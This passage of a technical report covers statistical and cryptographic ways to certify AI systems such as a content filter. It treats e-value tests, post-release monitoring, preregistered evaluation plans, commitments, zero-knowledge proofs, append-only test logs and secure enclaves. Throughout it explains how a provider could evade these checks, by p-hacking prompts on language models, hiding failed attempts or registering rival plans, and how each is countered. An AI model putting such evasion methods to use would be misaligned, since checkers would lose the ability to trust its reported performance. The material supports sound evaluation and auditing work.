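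With a constant stake of 0.421, each correct decision multiplies the capital by 1.021 and each error multiplies it by 0.6. A filter that makes no errors passes after 144 messages. One with a true error rate of 3% passes after about 615 on average, so it often needs fewer than the 1,000 messages of the fixed test. But being able to stop early makes the limit stricter at the 1,000th message, where a capital of 20 requires 33 errors or fewer, compared with 38 in the fixed test. This stake is too high for a filter with a true error rate of 4%. Its capital usually shrinks over a long run, because the occasional losses of 40% outweigh the many gains of 2.1% when they are multiplied together. At half the stake, this filter passes after about 2,660 messages on average. The provider can adjust the stake as results come in, as long as it sets each stake before seeing the next label.

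A confidence sequence uses the same idea to bound the risk. The provider runs a separate bet against every possible value of the risk and, after each message, keeps the values whose bets have not reached 20. With 95% probability, the true risk is among the remaining values at every sample size simultaneously.

E-values from successive rounds can be multiplied if each is valid given the earlier rounds. An e-value of 5 on one batch of fresh messages and 5 on the next gives 25, which is enough to pass. P-values cannot be combined this way. But an e-value computed on messages that the provider has already used to build the filter is no more valid than a p-value. E-values also do not account for unreported tests. A provider that tests 20 filters and reports the best needs an e-value of 400, and one that resets its e-value to 1 after a bad run has started a second test.

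### Calibrating, monitoring and choosing with e-values

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) uses e-processes to make Learn then Test sequential. The provider must still declare the list of settings in advance. Each setting has its own capital, and after each round the provider can drop poor settings and concentrate its labelling on promising ones. With 20 settings and a Bonferroni correction, a setting passes when its capital reaches 400.

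Dubey and Huo bet in the opposite direction to monitor a question-answering service after release. Their capital grows when the service misses the right answer more often than its certificate allows, and an alarm sounds when the capital reaches $1/\delta_e$. They never reset the capital, even when the operator replaces the model. If $\delta_{\mathrm{cal}}$ is the combined budget for all the calibration certificates, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_e+\delta_{\mathrm{cal}}$. They tested the monitor with a total budget of 5% by replaying a language model's answers to benchmark questions. The alarm sounded within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change.

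The monitor can stay silent even when the service misses its original target. The model swap described earlier raised the miss rate to 15.4%, which is above the 10% target but within the certified 17.5%, so it should not trigger an alarm.

E-values can also correct for choosing among models. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation*, start from a declared list of $K$ models, let the user pick any subset by any method, and then use the same data to estimate the whole distribution of some measure for each chosen model, such as its response time. They control the false coverage rate, the expected share of chosen models whose error band is wrong somewhere. For 1,000 measurements and a rate of 5%, their formula with its best setting gives these margins, in percentage points:

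| Models chosen | E-value method | Union bound over all models | Half the data to choose, half to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 6.1 |

When the provider always picks exactly one model, the false coverage rate is the chance that this model's band is wrong, which is what a checker wants to know. But in that case the ordinary union bound never gives a wider band than the e-value method, so the newer e-value method has no advantage. The e-value method helps when the user keeps many models, but then up to 5% of the bands may be wrong on average, or 25 out of 500.

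### An error that recalculation can catch

To recompute a sequential certificate, the checker needs every result in order, the rule for the shares or stakes, and a record of which data each test used. The checker can then verify the arithmetic, which is easier to get wrong than in a single binomial test. The checker must still trust that the list of tests is complete, unless someone other than the tester kept the record.

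Opoku and Banahene disclose such a mistake in their own auditing software. The theorem behind their confidence sequence multiplies a squared deviation by four in one place and divides by four in another. Up to version 0.1.14, the code omitted the multiplication, so the variance term was a quarter of its proper size. In simulated tosses of a fair coin, the intervals missed the true value at some point in 18.6% of runs, against a nominal 5%. On a more skewed two-valued distribution, they missed it in 7.6%.

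On data resembling their real audits, however, the faulty intervals missed the true value in only 1.4% of runs, so a trial on typical data would have made the code look sound. Correcting the code made the intervals in one audit 1.37 to 1.57 times as wide. The software now includes a coverage test on data that take only the lowest and highest permitted values, where the fault had been most visible. A checker who reran the provider's old package would have reproduced the wrong intervals exactly, but programming the bound independently from the published theorem would have exposed the discrepancy.

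## Preregistering the evaluation plan

A checker who writes their own code to compute a bound can find errors in the provider's code, but cannot detect choices the provider made after seeing the data. The provider can rule out such choices by preregistering the evaluation, which means fixing and timestamping the plan before getting access to the data that will determine the result.

In Gelman and Loken's notation, the provider then computes $T(y;\phi)$ instead of $T(y;\phi(y))$. If the provider that dropped song lyrics had registered that decision, its chance of a false certificate would have been 5% instead of 13%. Dropping lyrics might still be a bad idea, but the errors in this sample would not have influenced the decision.

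A plan can also include alternative analyses, as Opoku and Banahene show, if the provider lists them all beforehand and corrects for their number. A provider that wants to decide later which of ten message types to drop would test each of the ten versions at the 0.5% level. It could make at most 28 errors on the remaining 900 messages, compared with 34 if it had named the type in advance.

### A complete plan for the content filter

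Suppose the content filter is a language model that reads each message with a fixed prompt and returns a harm score. The provider has 20 possible thresholds and expects the 8th to give the fewest errors. Its plan might read as follows:

| Item | Registered decision |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.2, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights, with all sampling settings |
| Population | All messages containing text that users post on the website in the four weeks after registration |
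| Sampling | 1,000 independent random draws from this population, made by the checker |
| Exclusions | None for ambiguity, length or topic |
| Labels | Two people label each message without seeing the filter's score, and a third settles disagreements |
| Prompt and scoring | The exact prompt, attached. A valid output is one whole number from 0 to 100, and the filter blocks scores above the threshold |
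| Loss | 1 if the decision differs from the label, otherwise 0 |
| Target level and failure probability | 5% and 5% |
| List of settings | Thresholds 8 to 20, in that order |
| Correction | Fixed-sequence testing. A threshold passes with 38 errors or fewer, and testing stops at the first failure |
| Final choice | The highest threshold that passes. If threshold 8 fails, no certificate |
| Stopping rule | Label all 1,000 messages before counting any errors, and add none afterwards |
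| Failed runs | Repeat an invalid output once with the same settings. A second failure counts as an error at every threshold. After a server crash, resume at the next message and keep the log |
| Deviations | Any departure from the lines above, reported with its date and reason. A change to the model, prompt, population, loss, thresholds or pass mark after the draw voids the certificate |

The less prominent lines of the plan can decide the result. Suppose the filter makes 30 errors at threshold 8 and returns no valid score for another 15 messages. The filter passes easily if the provider leaves those 15 out, but fails with a total of 45 if they count as errors. Either rule could be reasonable, but a provider that chooses between them after seeing the counts has two chances to pass.

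The population line also limits the test to messages that users had not yet written when the provider registered the plan, so nobody can have tuned the filter to them. The certificate covers only traffic from those four weeks, however, and extending it to later months requires assuming that traffic stays similar.

### What registration changed in clinical trials

Medicine has the longest experience with registered plans. The American register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries, according to Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026).

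*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large, publicly funded trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later (8%).

We would expect this drop if researchers had previously chosen among outcomes after seeing the data, but a before-and-after comparison cannot establish the cause. Standard treatment improved over the same decades, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit, and researchers may have found the most effective drugs first. Kaplan and Irvin could discount two other explanations, because the share of trials with a placebo group had not changed and industry sponsorship was unrelated to the results. Vaccaro cites studies with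 a similar pattern in psychology, where preregistered research reported smaller effects and more null results, although researchers who choose to register may also be more careful in other ways.

Studies of outcome switching are more direct, because they compare each published trial with its own registered plan. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 trials, of which only 147 had registered a clearly stated main outcome before they ended. In 46 of these 147 (31%), the published main outcome differed from the registered one. Mathieu and colleagues could judge the effect of the change in 23 of the 46, and in 19 of those it favoured a significant result.

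Leading journals did not reliably catch such changes. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked 67 trials soon after five major medical journals published them. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the registered main outcomes and added about five undeclared outcomes per trial. The team sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of those letters. Registration made the switching visible only to someone who compared the registered plan with the article, so a checker of AI certificates should make that comparison routinely.

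### Proposals for AI evaluations

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) describes a small study based on interviews with machine-learning researchers who tried a preregistration template on a sample prediction task. It reports that several of them might have produced biased estimates of performance on new data if they had not kept to the protocol.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for evaluating any kind of AI system. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation, write a project plan and register it before running anything. They may return to an earlier stage if they document and justify the change. Carro and colleagues worked through six use cases and expect the protocol to help small and medium-sized teams most. They also criticise recent system cards from the largest developers for giving little information about why the developers chose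 their benchmarks or whether they ran others without reporting them.

PREP-Eval is meant to be iterative, so one round of evaluation may lead to new goals and a second round. That works well for learning about a system, but for a certificate, the second round would need new test messages as well as a new plan.

Vaccaro discusses behavioural experiments on AI agents, such as tests of how a language model negotiates or makes moral choices. An extra run takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas an extra experiment with human participants costs enough to discourage researchers from trying every set-up. To show how much the set-up matters, she simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. She varied the model family, system prompt, distance of the anchor, way of presenting it, question and treatment of outliers, which gave 2,430 versions.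 The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all showed anchoring and present them as a robustness check.

Her template requires the exact model version, the verbatim prompts, the sampling settings, the retry limits and the treatment of refusals. If another language model grades the answers, the researcher also registers that model and its prompt. The researcher also reports how many prompts and models they tried in pilot testing, because the registered prompt may have been the one that gave the expected result. This matters more in such experiments than for the content filter, because a prompt chosen for its lucky result may well produce that result again if the same model answers the same questions. The content filter is tested on 1,000 fresh messages, so luck in the pilot does not carry over.

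The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to benchmark tests of language models, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the guide as voluntary practices for defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and reporting results, and mentions no requirement to register a plan. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding proposal for a registration format, says the draft itself compares documenting criteria in advance with scientific preregistration. But if evaluators keep that documentation private, a checker has no proof of when they wrote it.

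Few evaluators seem to preregister anything so far. The same proposal reports that Evaluation Cards, the reporting system by Reuel and colleagues, found that none of 635 benchmarks had the preregistration field filled in. The proposal's author is raising money to fill this gap, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

### Registering for a model that does not yet exist

Once a company releases a language model, a researcher can try many versions of a study on it and then register only the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not been released yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs it on the first eligible model that comes out.

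Preregistration aims to prevent p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate public language models, so the correct share of AI-written reviews is zero. In the other, the model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs. An attempt at p-hacking succeeded if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

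They used 11 configurations. One was a plain prompt, and five each added a request to consider the desired answer, detailed instructions, leading hints, worked examples, or a favourable description of the study with rules for unclear cases. Two kept the plain prompt but changed how randomly the model chose its words. The last three gave the model ten items at a time. The 20 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Fourteen were released before Thomas and colleagues registered their own plan on 25 March 2026, and six afterwards.

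| Comparison | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all 20 models | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries, all 20 models | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Registered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The first eligible model for the registered test was xAI's Grok 4.20. The seven hacks had worked on GPT 5.4, which came out shortly before the registration and was not among the earlier models listed in it. Thomas and colleagues disclose this and consider it irrelevant to the confirmatory test, although the figure of six out of seven depends on it. The conclusion still holds without GPT 5.4, because all five hacks that worked on GPT 5.3 Chat, the latest model on the registered list, failed on Grok 4.20.

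Much of the protection exists because most configurations don't produce the false result on a given model anyway. Across all the valid results, 12% reached the threshold for peer reviews and 24% did for food diaries. After a success on one model, the same configuration succeeded on the next 26% of the time for reviews and 27% for diaries. A hack of the review task was therefore about twice as likely to work on the next model as an average configuration, while a hack of the diary task was hardly more likely to. Many of the diary hacks may have been noise, since 100 coin tosses give at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold to detect small shifts, and note that a one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%. Only two of the 184 valid diary results reached that level.

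They also considered researchers who strategically register either the configuration with the largest false effect on the latest model or the one that has worked most often so far. At least 60% of hacks still failed. If all the eligible models came from one company, at least 50% failed, though some of these samples were small. When they built a real effect into the diaries, the next model detected it about as often as a second run of the same model did.

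Waiting for a newer model without preregistering gives less protection, because the researcher can start the search again once the model is out. Four of the six later models were vulnerable to at least one of the 11 hacks. Registering adds a median wait of only about ten days until the next eligible release.

A provider could use this method if a language model labels its test messages. It would stop the provider from searching for a prompt that makes the filter look good. But about a quarter of hacks survive, so the method can't guarantee a failure probability anywhere near 5%. It also doesn't remove errors that successive models share. If they all mistake sarcastic threats for harmless jokes, a registered labelling procedure will too.

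### A locked audit in two rounds

Opoku and Banahene's AuditLock is a fuller example of a preregistered plan, and its failures are documented. In AuditLock, a statistical office trains the same prediction model once on real data and once on a synthetic copy, then compares the two models' losses on a protected audit sample. The synthetic copy passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within a tolerance. The office fixes the candidate copies, analyses, tolerances and schedule before anyone opens the audit sample.

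The office also names a negative control, a deliberately bad candidate that should fail. In AuditLock, this is a table made by resampling each column separately, which destroys the relations between columns. If the control passes, the test is too lenient to tell good copies from bad ones. The control passed on two early data sets, on bank marketing and diabetes, and Opoku and Banahene excluded both.

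A control can also fail for the wrong reason. On data about online shoppers, the control's estimated gap was 0.049, well within the tolerance of 0.075. It failed only because the margin of 0.051 put the upper end of the interval above the tolerance. Opoku and Banahene therefore tightened the rule to require that the lower end of the control's interval exceed the tolerance. A control for the content filter could be a copy with a fifth of its decisions reversed at random. If that copy passed, something would be wrong with the labels or the scoring code.

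They then ran two rounds of audits under locked plans. Each round had ten candidates: the negative control, a second real sample that ought to pass, two simple statistical generators, and two kinds of neural network trained with three random seeds each. The first simple generator, a Gaussian copula, reproduces the distribution of each column and the correlations between columns. The second draws each column separately, given the outcome the prediction model has to predict.

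| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Households in Pennsylvania and Illinois, and a table of telescope readings | Households in Ohio and Georgia, each with two prediction models |
| Tolerance | 0.02 throughout | 0.010 or 0.015 |
| Negative control clearly outside the tolerance | 3 of 3 tests | 4 of 4 tests |
| Gaussian copula passed | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Column-by-column generator passed | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
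| Neural networks passed | 1 of 18 fits | None of 12 tables |

The first round was an easy test of the method because the rule for setting tolerances included a minimum of 0.02, which turned out to determine every tolerance. Opoku and Banahene removed the minimum for the second round and wrote down six predictions. Five were correct. They also predicted that the column-by-column generator would not pass at a tolerance of 0.010 or less, but it passed in Georgia, with an upper end of 0.0094. They report this as a failed prediction. Without the written record, they could easily have presented the narrow pass as expected.

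The second-round outcome also depended on a rounding rule. To set the tolerance, Opoku and Banahene calculated how large a gap two samples of real data usually show, then rounded up to the next multiple of 0.005. Without the rounding, no candidate would have passed. Opoku and Banahene knew the copula's first-round results when they decided to keep the rule. The second-round intervals are still valid because the new audit data played no part in that decision. But locking the tolerance doesn't show that it is sensible, so a checker would need a separate reason to accept a gap of 0.010.

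The proof of timing is weak, so an outsider has to trust Opoku and Banahene about the order of events. They recorded digital fingerprints of the plans and files in a log on their own system, and obtained public timestamps only after the audits. In the log, each plan is locked at most eight seconds before its audit starts, and in several cases both entries show the same second. They also locked some later cases after reading earlier audits, though they used the same code and seeds.

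In their audit on the Adult data set of census records, Opoku and Banahene locked the final list of candidates after a faulty run earlier that day had tested four candidates on the same 16,000 audit records. They had written the tolerance, analysis and schedule into a file beforehand, but its timestamp is only three minutes earlier than that of the first results, so they concede that someone could have seen interim results. Afterwards they added another neural network and changed the random seeds. They disclose all this and no longer treat the Adult result as a valid certificate.

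### Ways around a registered plan, and what it costs

A provider can register a plan so vague that it rules out almost nothing. A rule such as "We will exclude unusable messages" would have allowed the content-filter provider to drop the song lyrics. Thomas and colleagues require eligibility rules precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any newly released model qualifies. The same standard can apply to the whole plan. Two analysts who receive the plan and the raw data should reach the same error count without asking the provider anything.

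The provider can also register several rival plans and show the checker only the one that succeeds. If it registers five plans for equally bad filters just over the limit and tests each on its own fresh messages, the chance that at least one passes is about 20%, and any certificate would have a genuine timestamp. Thomas and colleagues reply that registries have some defences. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework (OSF) makes every registration public after a set period. A provider could avoid both by spreading its plans over several registries. A checker can prevent this by accepting plans from only one registry, where the provider must use its own name, and by making all the plans share one error budget.

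A plan written after looking at the data is harder to detect, because a timestamp shows only that the plan existed by a certain time. To exclude this possibility, the timestamp has to be earlier than the first access to the data, which is easy to establish if the data did not yet exist or if someone other than the provider was holding them. In *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, the registration's timestamp is earlier than the posting of the manuscript. That rules out changes to the plan after publication, but researchers usually have their data long before they post a manuscript. The study does list its deviations from the plan, which many studies do not.

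A timestamp can't show that a public benchmark's test data was new when the plan was registered. The provider may have tested earlier filters on it for years, and the model may have seen the answers in training. Registering a plan still prevents the provider from changing the scoring rule later. Blind test sets are a better way to ensure that the data is new. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a service, announced by NIST in July 2026, that tests developers' models on data the developers can't access. It begins with models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

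Researchers can still follow up unexpected findings after registering a plan, although the most common complaint about registration is that it prevents this. Suppose the provider discovers after the test that the labellers misread a dozen song lyrics, and that correcting the labels would lower the count from 45 errors to 36. The filter still fails under the registered plan, but the provider may publish the corrected count beside the registered one, labelled as exploratory. It may also use all 1,000 messages to improve its next filter or its labelling instructions. It needs a new plan and new messages only for the next certificate. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system for generating personalised content, follows the same rule. It used earlier cases only for diagnosis, limited the number of changes to the system, kept every failed attempt, and did not reuse the formal test data as independent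 evidence once the researchers had seen them.

This can be expensive if labels are scarce, and an acceptable filter may fail because of a mistake in the plan. A provider can reduce that risk by rehearsing the whole procedure on messages it will not use in the final test.

### The evidence a checker needs

For a certificate based on a registered plan, the checker should ask for:

1. **Proof that the plan predates access.** This includes the complete plan, a timestamp from someone other than the provider, and a record of when the test data came into existence or when their holder first released them.
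2. **Every plan registered.** The provider should list all its plans for this filter and for earlier versions, including those it withdrew or never carried out, and show how they share the failure probability.
3. **Every deviation.** For each one, the checker needs to know what changed, when and why, and whether anyone had seen any results by then. Where possible, the provider should also report the result under the original plan.
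4. **Every result.** This covers all the thresholds tested, the invalid outputs, the interrupted runs and the registered tests that led to no certificate.

The checker can compare the plan with the results line by line and, if the registry is public, search it for other plans. But a provider that already held the messages could have tested 20 filters on them privately, registered a plan for the best one and followed it exactly. The checker would find nothing wrong with any of the four items, because none of them records tests run outside the plan.

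## Proving the test history to a checker

A registered plan protects the checker only if the provider ran no tests outside it, and so far the checker has had to take the provider's word for that. The same is true of a declared list of settings or number of queries. Cryptography can replace some of these declarations with proofs, but it is much harder for a provider to prove how many other scores it obtained than to prove how it obtained a given score.

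### Commitments and proofs of evaluation

The basic tool is a commitment, a cryptographic record that fixes a model or plan without revealing it. To commit to its content filter, the provider feeds the filter's weights and a secret random number into a public function, then publishes the short output. A commitment must be hiding, so that the output reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, so that the provider cannot later find a different filter that gives the same output (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*). The random number matters most when there are few possibilities. Without it, anyone who saw a commitment to one of 20 thresholds could compute the output for all 20 and see which one matched.

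A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider convince the checker that a statement about the committed filter is true without revealing anything else about it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that produces such proofs for test scores:

1. The provider converts the model into a circuit of arithmetic operations and publishes a fingerprint of its weights.
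2. It runs the model on the test data in the usual way.
3. For each case, it generates a proof that weights with this fingerprint turn this input into this output.
4. It publishes all the proofs together, or combines them into a single proof of the overall score.

If the provider publishes the separate proofs, the checker can see every output and look for groups with a higher error rate. The combined proof can hide the outputs.

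After release, a customer can challenge the provider to prove that the certified weights produced a particular answer. If the provider has secretly switched to a filter that decides 10% of messages differently, 30 random challenges will expose the switch about 96% of the time, but only about a quarter of the time if the filters differ on 1% of messages.

Proofs are quick to check but slow to generate. For a small language model with 250,000 parameters, South and colleagues took 2,781 seconds to generate each proof and less than three seconds to verify it. They also needed a 219-gigabyte key. Proving one output for each of 1,000 messages would take about 32 days on one machine, although the proofs can run in parallel. Proofs for a small image classifier took only about three seconds each.

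Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, define this kind of certification as proof that a reported score comes from the declared test data and the committed model under a stated protocol. A checker could already establish this by running the filter, but the proof keeps the weights secret. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A provider could commit to 20 filters, test them all and publish a valid proof for only the best. It could also test one filter on 20 data sets, declare only the most favourable and still produce a valid proof.

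### Committing before anyone draws the data

Luck and colleagues propose a protocol, commit-sample-prove, in which the order of events protects the checker:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The checker draws a test set from the population and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the pass mark on that test set.

Luck and colleagues show that a model can pass on audit data its provider knew beforehand and fail on fresh data from the same population. They also reviewed nine earlier certification schemes. Most did not say when the provider sees the audit data, or assumed that the provider's model or training data could be trusted. Even the schemes that avoided these problems certified only the score on the chosen data and gave no bound on the risk.

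The protocol's accuracy version does give such a bound. Let $t$ be the error rate the provider is aiming for and $\gamma$ a slack. The checker accepts if the measured error rate on $n$ fresh cases is at most $t+\gamma$. Two statements then hold, each with a failure probability of at most $2e^{-2n\gamma^2}$:

- a model with a true error rate of at most $t$ passes;
- a model with a true error rate above $t+2\gamma$ fails.

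With a slack of 0.02, 10,000 samples bring both failure probabilities below 0.001. With a slack of 0.01, it takes 40,000.

To certify the content filter at 5% with 10,000 messages, the provider would have to aim for 1%, and the pass mark would be 3%, or 300 errors. The exact binomial test would allow about 430 errors at a failure probability of 0.1%. The checker can use that test instead, because the protocol's main theorem holds for any pass mark whose error probabilities are known. The theorem also covers the usual test on 1,000 messages, which allows up to 38 errors.

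### Why the checker must still count attempts

If the checker draws fresh data after the commitment and the provider gets only one attempt, the checker does not need to know about the provider's earlier experiments. The provider may have tested 1,000 filters on its own messages, queried them adaptively and kept no records. Once it has committed to a filter, the filter errs on each fresh message with probability $R$, whatever the history. A filter just over the 5% limit therefore has a 4.3% chance of passing. Two providers with different histories can still submit identical files, but the same bound applies to both.

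If the provider can try again, each attempt is another chance to pass by luck, even with fresh data. After ten attempts with filters just over the limit, the chance of at least one false certificate is about 36%. The checker therefore has to count every attempt against a single error budget, for example by alpha spending.

A provider can hide an attempt in at least three ways. The first is to abandon it. A provider that receives 1,000 labelled messages can count its filter's errors within minutes and, if there are 45, report a technical fault instead of completing the proof. An attempt should therefore count from the moment the checker releases the data. *Hard to Fool* (2026) describes a similar rule in a system that uses a language model to search for findings in financial data. For tests registered before their data exist, the software logs a receipt before it reads any of the data, and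 it judges each test only once.

A provider can also publish 20 commitments before the draw and then complete the proof only for the filter that did best. Using fresh messages for all 20 filters doesn't prevent this selection, so the checker should count every commitment as a test, which lowers the limit to 31 errors.

A provider that fails with one checker can go to another. Each checker sees a single attempt and can apply the limit of 38 errors correctly, yet the provider has as many chances to pass as there are checkers. The checkers can prevent this only by sharing a record of attempts.

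The provider usually sees the messages during the audit, so the checker can't reuse them, and collecting fresh data for every attempt is expensive. Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives, which are to keep the test data hidden with further cryptography or to audit the model continuously on its users' data.

### Test logs that nobody can quietly edit

A test log is a shared, append-only record of every test run on a protected data set, in order. The log in *Hard to Fool* covers trials, crashes and uses of the holdout data. Each entry includes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the entry before it. If someone edits, removes or reorders an entry, the later hashes no longer match.

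This doesn't stop someone who controls the whole log from rebuilding it from the beginning with a different history. To prevent that, an outsider has to hold a recent fingerprint from the original log. AuditLock's log lacked this protection during its audits.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until a single top fingerprint depends on every entry. In a log with a million entries, about 20 fingerprints can prove that a particular test is included. A similarly short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Two checkers can compare top fingerprints to tell whether a provider has shown them different logs.

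None of these techniques shows that a log is complete. A provider with its own copy of the data can run a test on another machine and record nothing. The log is complete only if nobody can obtain a result without creating an entry.

### How STAR ties each result to a log entry

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues designed STAR to meet this condition for scientific data sets that many research groups use. The data owner releases one part of the data for exploration and encrypts the rest for validation. STAR then works in three stages:

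1. **Setup.** The owner publishes the encrypted data with a description of the columns and gives each of several servers, perhaps at different universities, a share of the decryption key. The owner also opens a public log with its test counter at zero, and can then go offline.
2. **Testing.** A researcher computes a statistical test directly on the encrypted data. The encryption permits this, but the result is encrypted too. The researcher sends it to the servers, which can decrypt it only if all of them contribute their shares. When they do, they write the result to the log.
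3. **Audit.** Anyone can download the log and check whether a claimed discovery stayed within the error budget, without contacting the researcher, the owner or the servers.

Each log entry is also the test's certificate. It contains the test's index (its place in the sequence), which test was run and the result. Researchers can run any number of encrypted calculations, but they learn nothing from them until the servers decrypt a result and log it.

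The encryption handles additions well but allows only two or three multiplications in a row and no division. The researcher therefore computes the numerator and denominator of the test statistic separately, and the servers jointly do the division before they reveal the answer.

STAR implements four standard tests, none of which is an error count, but an error count would be simpler. Suppose that the provider can read the messages and only the labels are encrypted. Let $y$ be 1 if the right decision is "block" and 0 if it is "allow", and let $d$ be the filter's decision in the same code. The filter's error on that message is

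$$d+(1-2d)\,y.$$

The provider knows $d$, so it needs only additions and multiplications by known numbers to compute the encrypted error count. However, a provider that can read the messages can also label them itself and count the errors privately. This arrangement would work much better for data whose labels an outsider can't guess, such as whether a patient later fell ill, than for a content filter's data.

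Suppose a provider presents a certificate for a version that made 35 errors on 1,000 cases, with a p-value of 0.0142. With the alpha-investing settings from the earlier example, the threshold for a first test is 0.0361, so the version would pass if this were the first test. But the certificate's index is 2, so the auditor looks up entry 1 and finds that an earlier version made 41 errors, with a p-value of 0.106. That failure reduced the budget from 0.05 to 0.0125, which lowered the threshold for the second test to 0.0093. The auditor therefore rejects the certificate. The provider cannot hide the first test, because the auditor would see from the index that an entry was missing.

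But a complete log can still contain invalid p-values. The provider that built a majority vote from 200 disclosed failures would pass a STAR audit. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues note that a revealed statistic may help a researcher guess the outcome of a later test, and describe a version of STAR in which the servers reveal only whether a result is significant. Even with that version, the provider needs a correction like Feng and colleagues'.

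In experiments on data sets of up to 10,000 rows, setup took less than 32 minutes. Each test took between a few seconds and about nine minutes with three to five servers, some as far apart as the United States, Germany, Brazil and Japan. This is several orders of magnitude slower than testing unencrypted data, but quick enough for researchers who run a few tests a day. Renting the researcher's machine cost about $915 a month, and each server about $110. The encryption library did not support shared decryption keys, so Servan-Schreiber and colleagues simulated that step with a single key. The experiments therefore estimate the design's running time and expense but do not test the protection the log depends on.

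### A third party, an enclave or shared computation

A provider usually wants to keep its filter secret, and a checker wants to keep its messages secret. In *TRUCE* (2024), Rajore, Chandran and colleagues compared ways to run a test under these conditions. For Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,153 samples, they measured:

| Arrangement | Whom both sides must trust | Time per sample | Data sent in total |
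|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | The third party | 0.053 seconds | 25.5 GB |
| Secure enclave | The hardware maker | 0.054 seconds | 25.5 GB |
| Shared computation | The cryptography and, in the fastest systems, each other to follow the protocol | 12.3 seconds | 199,000 GB |

The third party receives both the filter and the messages, runs the test and reports the result. It can also count the attempts and answer only "pass" or "fail", as the generic holdout requires. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues object that the third party may have its own interests and that nobody can verify what it did. That objection is weaker if the third party is a regulator that both sides already have to trust, and this arrangement then seems the most practical.

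A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. It can sign a statement, called an attestation, that records which code it ran on which inputs. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the model, the test data and the scoring code are loaded into an enclave, which signs fingerprints of all three together with the result and publishes the statement in a log. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) adds a mock version of the model's interface, so that the evaluator can write and debug a private test before the enclave runs it on the real model.

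Enclaves can cost much more than the table suggests. Schnabl and colleagues used ordinary processors, on which the enclave roughly doubled the cost. They report a cost 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that figure matches their price without the enclave. Their prices per 100,000 tokens were $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor, a ratio of about 48. Rajore and colleagues avoided nearly all of the enclave overhead by using graphics processors with a built-in confidential mode.

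Limited memory also forced Schnabl and colleagues to test a compressed version of their model. The compressed version answered 51.4% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the original on a graphics processor. An attestation can prove that a model is a compressed copy of the original, but a certificate for the copy does not bound the original's error rate.

An enclave doesn't count attempts either. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, it starts each session with empty memory and has no permanent storage. This protects users' data but leaves the enclave with no record of earlier audits. An operator that controls the network connection could run 20 audits and let only the best result reach the log. To prevent this, the enclave could decrypt the test data only after the log confirms a new entry for the attempt.

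Both sides also have to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from different makers, so that each checker can choose which attestation to believe. But this puts the model and the test data in several enclaves, and a successful attack on any one of them is enough to expose both.

In shared computation, the provider and the checker exchange encrypted intermediate results, and neither learns the other's input. For 1,000 messages of about the same length as the samples in the table, this would take around three and a half hours and 39,000 gigabytes of communication. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues rejected a design based entirely on shared computation because of such overhead and kept it only for the final division. Shared computation may also do little to convince anyone who took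 no part in it. Peng and colleagues rate the public verifiability of shared computation and enclaves as limited, and that of zero-knowledge proofs as strong.

### What the checker still has to take on trust

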